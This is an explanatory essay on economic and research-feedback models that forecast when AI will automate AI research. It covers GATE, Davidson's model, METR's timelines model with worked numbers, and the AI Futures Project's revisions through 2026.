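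Full automation has a much larger effect because the planner can then increase labour by buying chips. In an ordinary economy, population limits the supply of labour, so each additional factory adds less output than the one before. When AI can do every task, labour and capital can grow together. If land has no weight, doubling both the digital workforce and other capital approximately doubles output, and some of that output is reinvested in both.

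Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's results, including the median date of 2034 for full automation, as its own forecasts, and it considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. The program that solves the planner's problem can also make errors with some settings, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists.

### Criticisms of GATE

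In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE for applying software improvements to existing chips but hardware improvements only to new ones. His main criticism is that GATE holds constant the parameter for how well tasks substitute for each other. AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, which could change the path of automation as well as its speed.

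Golub also wants the model to include taxes, subsidies and other reasons for actual investment to differ from the planner's choices. GATE has an optional setting for one of these reasons, which is that companies don't receive all the benefits of their research. With this setting, the planner undervalues research and invests too little in it. But Golub points out that competition for a monopoly could make companies invest too much, and that they don't bear all the risks they create.

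Another GATE option makes investors uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, and Epoch AI expects this to slow investment. Slower investment is more realistic if investors fund expansion in steps. GATE's basic version probably has them spending too much too soon, unless competition also pushes real investors to spend heavily early on.

Golub also questions GATE's trade-off between training and inference. In GATE, a larger model can need less compute to do a difficult task, but companies usually charge the most per token for their largest models. Both could be true if larger models need fewer tokens, and he asks for an explicit account of this.

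He also notes that new kinds of work may appear as AI takes over old ones, which Epoch AI lists among GATE's limitations. New tasks that only people can do would delay full automation, which is when growth in the model is fastest.

### When several weak loops add up

Davidson's model and GATE leave out AI's contribution to research outside software and chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study a network of research fields in which progress in one raises productivity in others. Higher output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

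Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add up the strengths of the loops.

Suppose AI does all software research, and its labour is proportional to effective compute. Returns to software research are 0.8, so in the long run S grows 0.8 times as fast as E. AI also contributes to chip research, but with a weight of only 5%. Returns to chip research are 5, so AI makes P grow 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 times as fast as E. People's contribution to chip research and total spending on chips stay fixed. C then grows at the same rate as P in the long run, which gives:

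growth of E = growth of S + growth of P = (0.8 + 0.25) × growth of E

No steady positive growth rate satisfies this equation, because the right side is always 5% larger than the left. Growth therefore has to accelerate. The effect of doubling E shows the same thing:

| Active loops | Eventual gain in S | Eventual gain in P | Resulting gain in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.74x | None | 1.74x |
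| Chips only | None | 1.19x | 1.19x |
| Both | 1.74x | 1.19x | 2.07x |

Each doubling of E leads to slightly more than one further doubling when both loops operate, but to less than one when only one loop does, so the effect then fades.

The result is sensitive to the returns to chip research, which Eth and Davidson warn may be lower than historical estimates suggest. If these returns were 3 instead of 5, the total would be 0.95 and progress would slow down. An economic loop could make up the difference. If a 1% rise in E raised output by 0.1%, and spending on chips rose in proportion, the total would be 1.05 again. But AI investment is only about 1% of world output, so today's economic loop is probably much weaker.

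The same sum can be done with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 for the software loop, which they think is probably too high. At returns of 5, AI would need a weight of about 9% in chip research to bring the total to 1. A forecaster who tests only the software loop could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on modest progress elsewhere.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. Full automation of software research, combined with 5% automation in other fields, led to a singularity (the point at which the equations make growth infinite) within six years. This happened even when there were tasks AI couldn't do, as long as automation advanced quickly enough. In the two-loop example, raising AI's weight in chip research from 5% to 20% would bring the chip loop to 1 without any contribution from software.

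### How long each loop takes

The sum of the loops determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on how long each loop takes. A laboratory can use a better training method in its next run, but a better chip must be designed, tested and manufactured before anyone can install it. More chips may also require new fabrication plants, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, according to GATE. Data centres then need buildings and power.

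Suppose that in the two-loop example, all of the software response arrives after three months and all of the chip response after two years. The growth rate of the further improvements, g, then satisfies:

0.8 × e^(−0.25g) + 0.25 × e^(−2g) = 1

The size of successive improvements therefore grows by about 8% a year. If chips also responded within three months, the rate would be 22%. The slower chip loop still allows an acceleration, but makes it much more gradual.

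Davidson's model and GATE include different parts of these delays:

| Step | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Using new software in a finished model | No delay | No delay, because training is continuous |
| Turning chip research into leading chips | Delay | No delay |
| Building fabrication plants | Part of the delay for chips | Higher costs, but no waiting time |
| Replacing older chips | Gradual | Gradual |
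| Building power supply and data centres | No delay | Higher costs, but no waiting time |
| Adopting AI in workplaces | No delay | No delay |

In GATE, a planner who is willing to pay enough can expand the chip supply immediately, although real chip plants take time to build however much is spent. The model could therefore overestimate compute over the next two years even if its projection of investment over a decade is realistic. The compute projections that METR and the AI Futures Project use can include construction times, but they can't rise in response to faster AI progress.

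These delays are long compared with the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which would allow only about three generations of fabrication plants to be built in sequence. Chip research could contribute sooner through better chip designs for existing plants. AI might also shorten design and testing, but it would do less to speed up pouring concrete, installing machinery and connecting a site to the grid.

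## Two models run from start to finish

METR's timelines model and the AI Futures Model both combine projected labour and compute with a Jones law for software efficiency and a curve that converts effective compute into an automated share of the work. METR's model is small enough to work through by hand. The AI Futures Model has four times as many parameters, and its forecasts were revised three times in 2026, so it also has a limited track record.

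### METR's model in two equations

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model in about 15 hours, reduced it to these equations:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half))

L is human labour, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The first equation is the Jones law with a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort, and the second is the automation curve.

Kwa runs many simulations, drawing the uncertain values for each one from triangular distributions, which make values near the ends of a range unlikely. He doesn't publish a single representative run, so the last column below is a worked example that uses values near the middle of his ranges.

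| Quantity | Kwa's assumption | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year | 5x a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.86 (v = 0.35) |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Labour's share, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.25 (α = 0.225, ζ = 0.675) |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Same |
| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then ever more slowly | Same, with 2x growth in 2029 |

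### A run from 2026 to 2033

While labour doubles and compute grows 2.6x, research effort grows 2^0.225 × 2.6^0.675, or about 2.23x a year. Dividing the logarithmic rate by β gives the growth in S that these inputs can sustain:

ln 2.23 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.33

That is about 3.8x a year, well below the model's starting rate of 5x. Software progress would therefore slow unless further automation added to research effort.

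One shortcut is to ignore this problem and assume that S grows 5x a year indefinitely, which makes E grow 13x a year. Raising f from 37.5% to 99% multiplies the ratio of automated to human tasks, f ÷ (1 − f), by 165. This requires E to grow by a factor of 165^(1/0.35), or about 2.2 million, which takes 5.7 years. With this shortcut, automation reaches 99% in September 2031.

The full calculation lets research effort and difficulty change during the year. In 2026, the automated share of tasks rises from 37.5% to 59%. People can concentrate on 41% of the tasks instead of 62.5%, which gives each remaining task 1.53 times as much attention. Raising 1.53 to the power of 0.225 gives 1.10, so this adds 10% to research effort, which grows 2.45x in total. S grows 4.8x, which makes improvements 4.8^0.6, or 2.56, times harder to find. Difficulty rises slightly more than effort, so growth in S slows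 from 5x a year to 4.7x.

Continuing in the same way gives:

| Start of year | C | S | f | Growth of S during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 4.8x |
| 2027 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 59% | 4.7x |
| 2028 | 6.8 | 22 | 78% | 4.8x |
| 2029 | 18 | 108 | 89% | 4.1x |
| 2030 | 35 | 450 | 94.6% | 3.4x |
| 2031 | 70 | 1,500 | 97.2% | 3.1x |
| 2032 | 137 | 4,700 | 98.5% | 2.9x |
| 2033 | 265 | 13,700 | 99.2% | |

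The automated share in the example passes 99% in September 2032. As expected, this is close to the median of Kwa's simulations, which his note gives as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

Changing one feature at a time shows where the date comes from:

| Growth of labour and compute | Automation adds to research effort | Years to 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2x and 2.6x | No | 6.2 |
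| Stays at 2x and 2.6x | Yes | 5.7 |
| Slows from 2029 | No | 7.5 |
| Slows from 2029 | Yes | 6.7 |

With steady inputs, the full calculation gives the same 5.7 years as the shortcut, because automation happens to make up for the growth that labour and compute can't sustain. The feedback brings the date forward by only six to ten months, while the slowdown in inputs delays it by a year. Most of the progress towards 2032 therefore comes from ordinary growth in compute and software.

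### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the December 2025 version, the forecaster guesses what time horizon such a system would have. The model then simulates progress with human researchers only, which converts the historical trend in horizons over time into a trend over effective compute. Extending that trend to the guessed horizon gives the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The coding automation curve must reach full automation at that level and match the forecaster's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

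The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. As the AI's research taste improves, the AI replaces people whose taste is worse than its own, and the model averages taste over those who remain. The company's research taste therefore improves slowly at first, while the AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

The third stage runs to superintelligence. It first reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all such tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The project acknowledges that its step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

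With Eli Lifland's median values, better research taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last. But compute also keeps growing, and the middle simulation gets from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in five years, according to the discussion of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

### Correcting the AI 2027 model

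An earlier model from the same group accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note later that year explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

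The older model forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger system than the Automated Coder. It had to match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, each 30 times faster and with 30 copies. With Lifland's median values, the older model put this in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gives December 2031. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year shift from the first of these dates:

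| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less effect from automated research before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as a research input | About 1 year |

Two mistakes contributed to the second row. The older model implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, which amounts to setting β to zero in the Jones law. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to the milestone. It accounted for about half of the excess, and the forecasters had also chosen an optimistic method for filling in the intermediate values.

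Critics had also objected that the older model mainly formalised its authors' beliefs and gave no new reason to expect an intelligence explosion to anyone who did not already expect one. The AI Futures Project, which admits to guessing many parameter values, defends the model as a way to make a forecaster's reasoning explicit. The two mistakes support that defence, since people could find them only because the reasoning was explicit.

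The later-dated of the older model's two versions gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't yet identify.

### From 2030 to 2028

The forecasters continue to adjust the new model's output. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, again to allow for unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. His 10th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027 and 2085. Kokotajlo added one year to all of the model's dates, although he intuitively favoured earlier ones.

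For the later stages, they instead adjusted the forecast toward faster progress, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raised the estimated chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%.

The next forecasts came within months:

| Median for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
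| December 2025, model output | 2029 | Late 2030 |
| December 2025, after adjustment | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly earlier starting points, late 2029 and early 2032, and explains the April revision. METR had released a new version of its time horizons and measured several new models, which stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo then cut his assumed doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

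Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would take six months at the new rate or nine at the old one. His median moved by about a year and a half, so at least half of the change came from the faster trend and the new measurements.

### Replacing the time horizon

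By August, the forecasters had two alternatives to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The wait for an Automated Coder is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts its arrival in May 2028.

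The wait depends more on present uplift than on the threshold. Setting the threshold at 32x, the uplift the full model implies for an Automated Coder, adds less than four months. The average present uplift in an internal Anthropic survey in April was 4x, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a present uplift of 1.2x, the wait is 33 months.

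The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

The other alternative is for the forecaster to guess how much yearly revenue the leading AI company would have when an Automated Coder arrives. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's values, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident.

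That agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be. The same person guessed the parameters for each method, and all three feed into the same projections of compute and labour. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, though they tried not to look at the results first.

Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, put his median at January 2029. His model output gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The three forecasters used the same model, but their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland.

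The August version also simulates the training run needed before a new algorithm can improve the leading model. This lengthens the later stages and makes very fast ones less likely. From August onwards, the forecasters give dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They had previously been inconsistent about this.

### The November revision

METR's October report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts more than any earlier evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

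All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was around 2030. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The authors used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
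| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation continues | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per capability point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first method discards every simulation that doesn't match the new estimate. The remaining simulations are the rare cases in which AI improved unusually fast, and they often start with AI that already has the research taste of a median researcher. The method also relies on the structure of a model under which the same evidence was unlikely. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, moved the dates later.

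They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that the analysis might contain mistakes because they had published it quickly. The dates from late 2027 to mid-2028 seem better supported than February, but most of these methods depend on data from one company, and the last method uses staff reports that may exaggerate how much AI helps.

Other readers of the METR report are less confident about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he points out that the results from Anthropic's released models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, so the case for a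 sustained acceleration also depends on the company's unreleased models. Naam, who cites internal data from Google as well as OpenAI, argues that the gap between forecasts like *AI 2027* and AI's performance on real work is widening.

METR's own timelines model would not have predicted a 1.7x speed-up either. In the worked example, f is about 56% in November 2026, which raises research effort by about 20% over what people could do without AI. A 70% increase would require f to be about 91%, which the example reaches in early 2029. Even with labour's exponent at the top of Kwa's range, f would have to be 78%. Either the estimate for Anthropic is too high, or Kwa's parameters make AI's contribution grow too slowly.

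### Which assumptions move the dates

The two models are sensitive to different parameters. In METR's, the difficulty exponent β and the speed of automation v have the largest effects. Kwa found that slow automation alone moves the median into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. The worked example reaches 99% automation in late 2028 if 1/v is 1.5, the fast end of his range, and in mid-2037 if it is 4.2, the slow end.

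Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He reasons that a later date would require both a slow automation curve and a high β. The second example casts doubt on this because it gives a date after 2036 with β still at 0.6. His colleague David Rein, who would set 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, leaves more room for such late dates than Kwa does.

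Labour's share of research effort has surprisingly little influence. Compute grows quickly because companies buy it, and effective labour grows quickly because of automation, so shifting weight between them changes the total only slightly.

In the AI Futures Model's original version, the most important parameter is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to Kwa, changing it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. During the discussion of the December post, one of the developers made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, and the date became January 2040. Kokotajlo found that a purely exponential trend delayed his own date by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that horizons doubled every four months, the date was 2030.

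Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine such a parameter, so he left it out of his model. The switch to coding uplift addresses the same weakness. The current doubling time and the horizon required for an Automated Coder also have large effects in the original version. After that milestone, how long the remaining stages take depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

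### Objections and replies

One reader of the December post argued that the case for ever-faster horizon growth concerns the measuring scale. If horizons lengthen unusually fast as effective compute grows, a given horizon becomes easier to reach, but replacing programmers still takes just as much effective compute. A model with a fixed horizon requirement would then predict the Automated Coder too early. One author replied that they chose a very long horizon as the requirement because it is direct evidence that a system could replace coders. This reply works only if long benchmark tasks resemble a programmer's real job.

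Another commenter objected to the required horizon, too, and thought that 3 years, let alone 125, was far more than AI would need before experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. One of the forecasters agreed that 125 years was too long and had chosen a lower value, but another thought a figure that large could be reasonable. Such a large disagreement about what the main input meant was a good reason to look for a different input.

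A third objection was that recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which companies could expand quickly only because they had started small. The reply was that the forecasters had already allowed for this by assuming a 5.5-month doubling time, slower than the recent trend. In April they shortened it to 4 and 4.5 months, which removed most of the allowance.

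Others questioned whether modelling the inputs helps at all. For semiconductors, a straight line through time fits past progress slightly better than one based on cumulative investment. One of the authors replied that if a huge change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should change it somewhat. Another commenter cited a comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues (2013), in which cumulative production predicted falling costs slightly better than time did. The difference was small because production usually grows exponentially, so predictions based on production and on time rarely differ. They would differ if compute growth slowed sharply, which is the situation these models are meant to handle.

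### The record so far

New growth rates alone can move a forecast by about a decade, as happened with Davidson's model. According to the AI Futures Project, his original date for AGI was 2040, and the updated one is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*AI 2027* also grades its own scenario against events. In April 2026, it put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. If development continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. By November, it put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

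These grades are hard to compare because the August range combines benchmarks, revenue, uplift and other measures, while the November comparison uses only AI's effect on the pace of research. In August, uplift was one of the measures furthest behind, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The scenario also described China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

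The group's dates moved later by several years and then earlier by a similar amount. The return to 2027 doesn't show that the first model was right, because its early date came partly from known errors. The cautious version of December 2025 did no better in its first year. With Lifland's median values, it estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1 at the time, and the later forecasts built on that model implied that what METR reported ten months afterwards was unlikely.

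A backtest would start the model in an earlier year, give it only the data available then, and compare its output with what followed. Kwa considers this probably infeasible for his model because AI automated so little research before 2025. If the worked example is run backwards at the same growth rates, automation raises research effort by about 2% at the start of 2024, 5% at the start of 2025 and 11% at the start of 2026. Uncertainty about the growth of S is many times larger than these increases, so a model without feedback would fit those years equally well.

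A backtest could still check the other half of the model, which links labour and compute to software progress. Useful data on the feedback begin in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is the first substantial observation. The AI Futures forecasters have already used that estimate to filter their simulations, so only later measurements can test the result.
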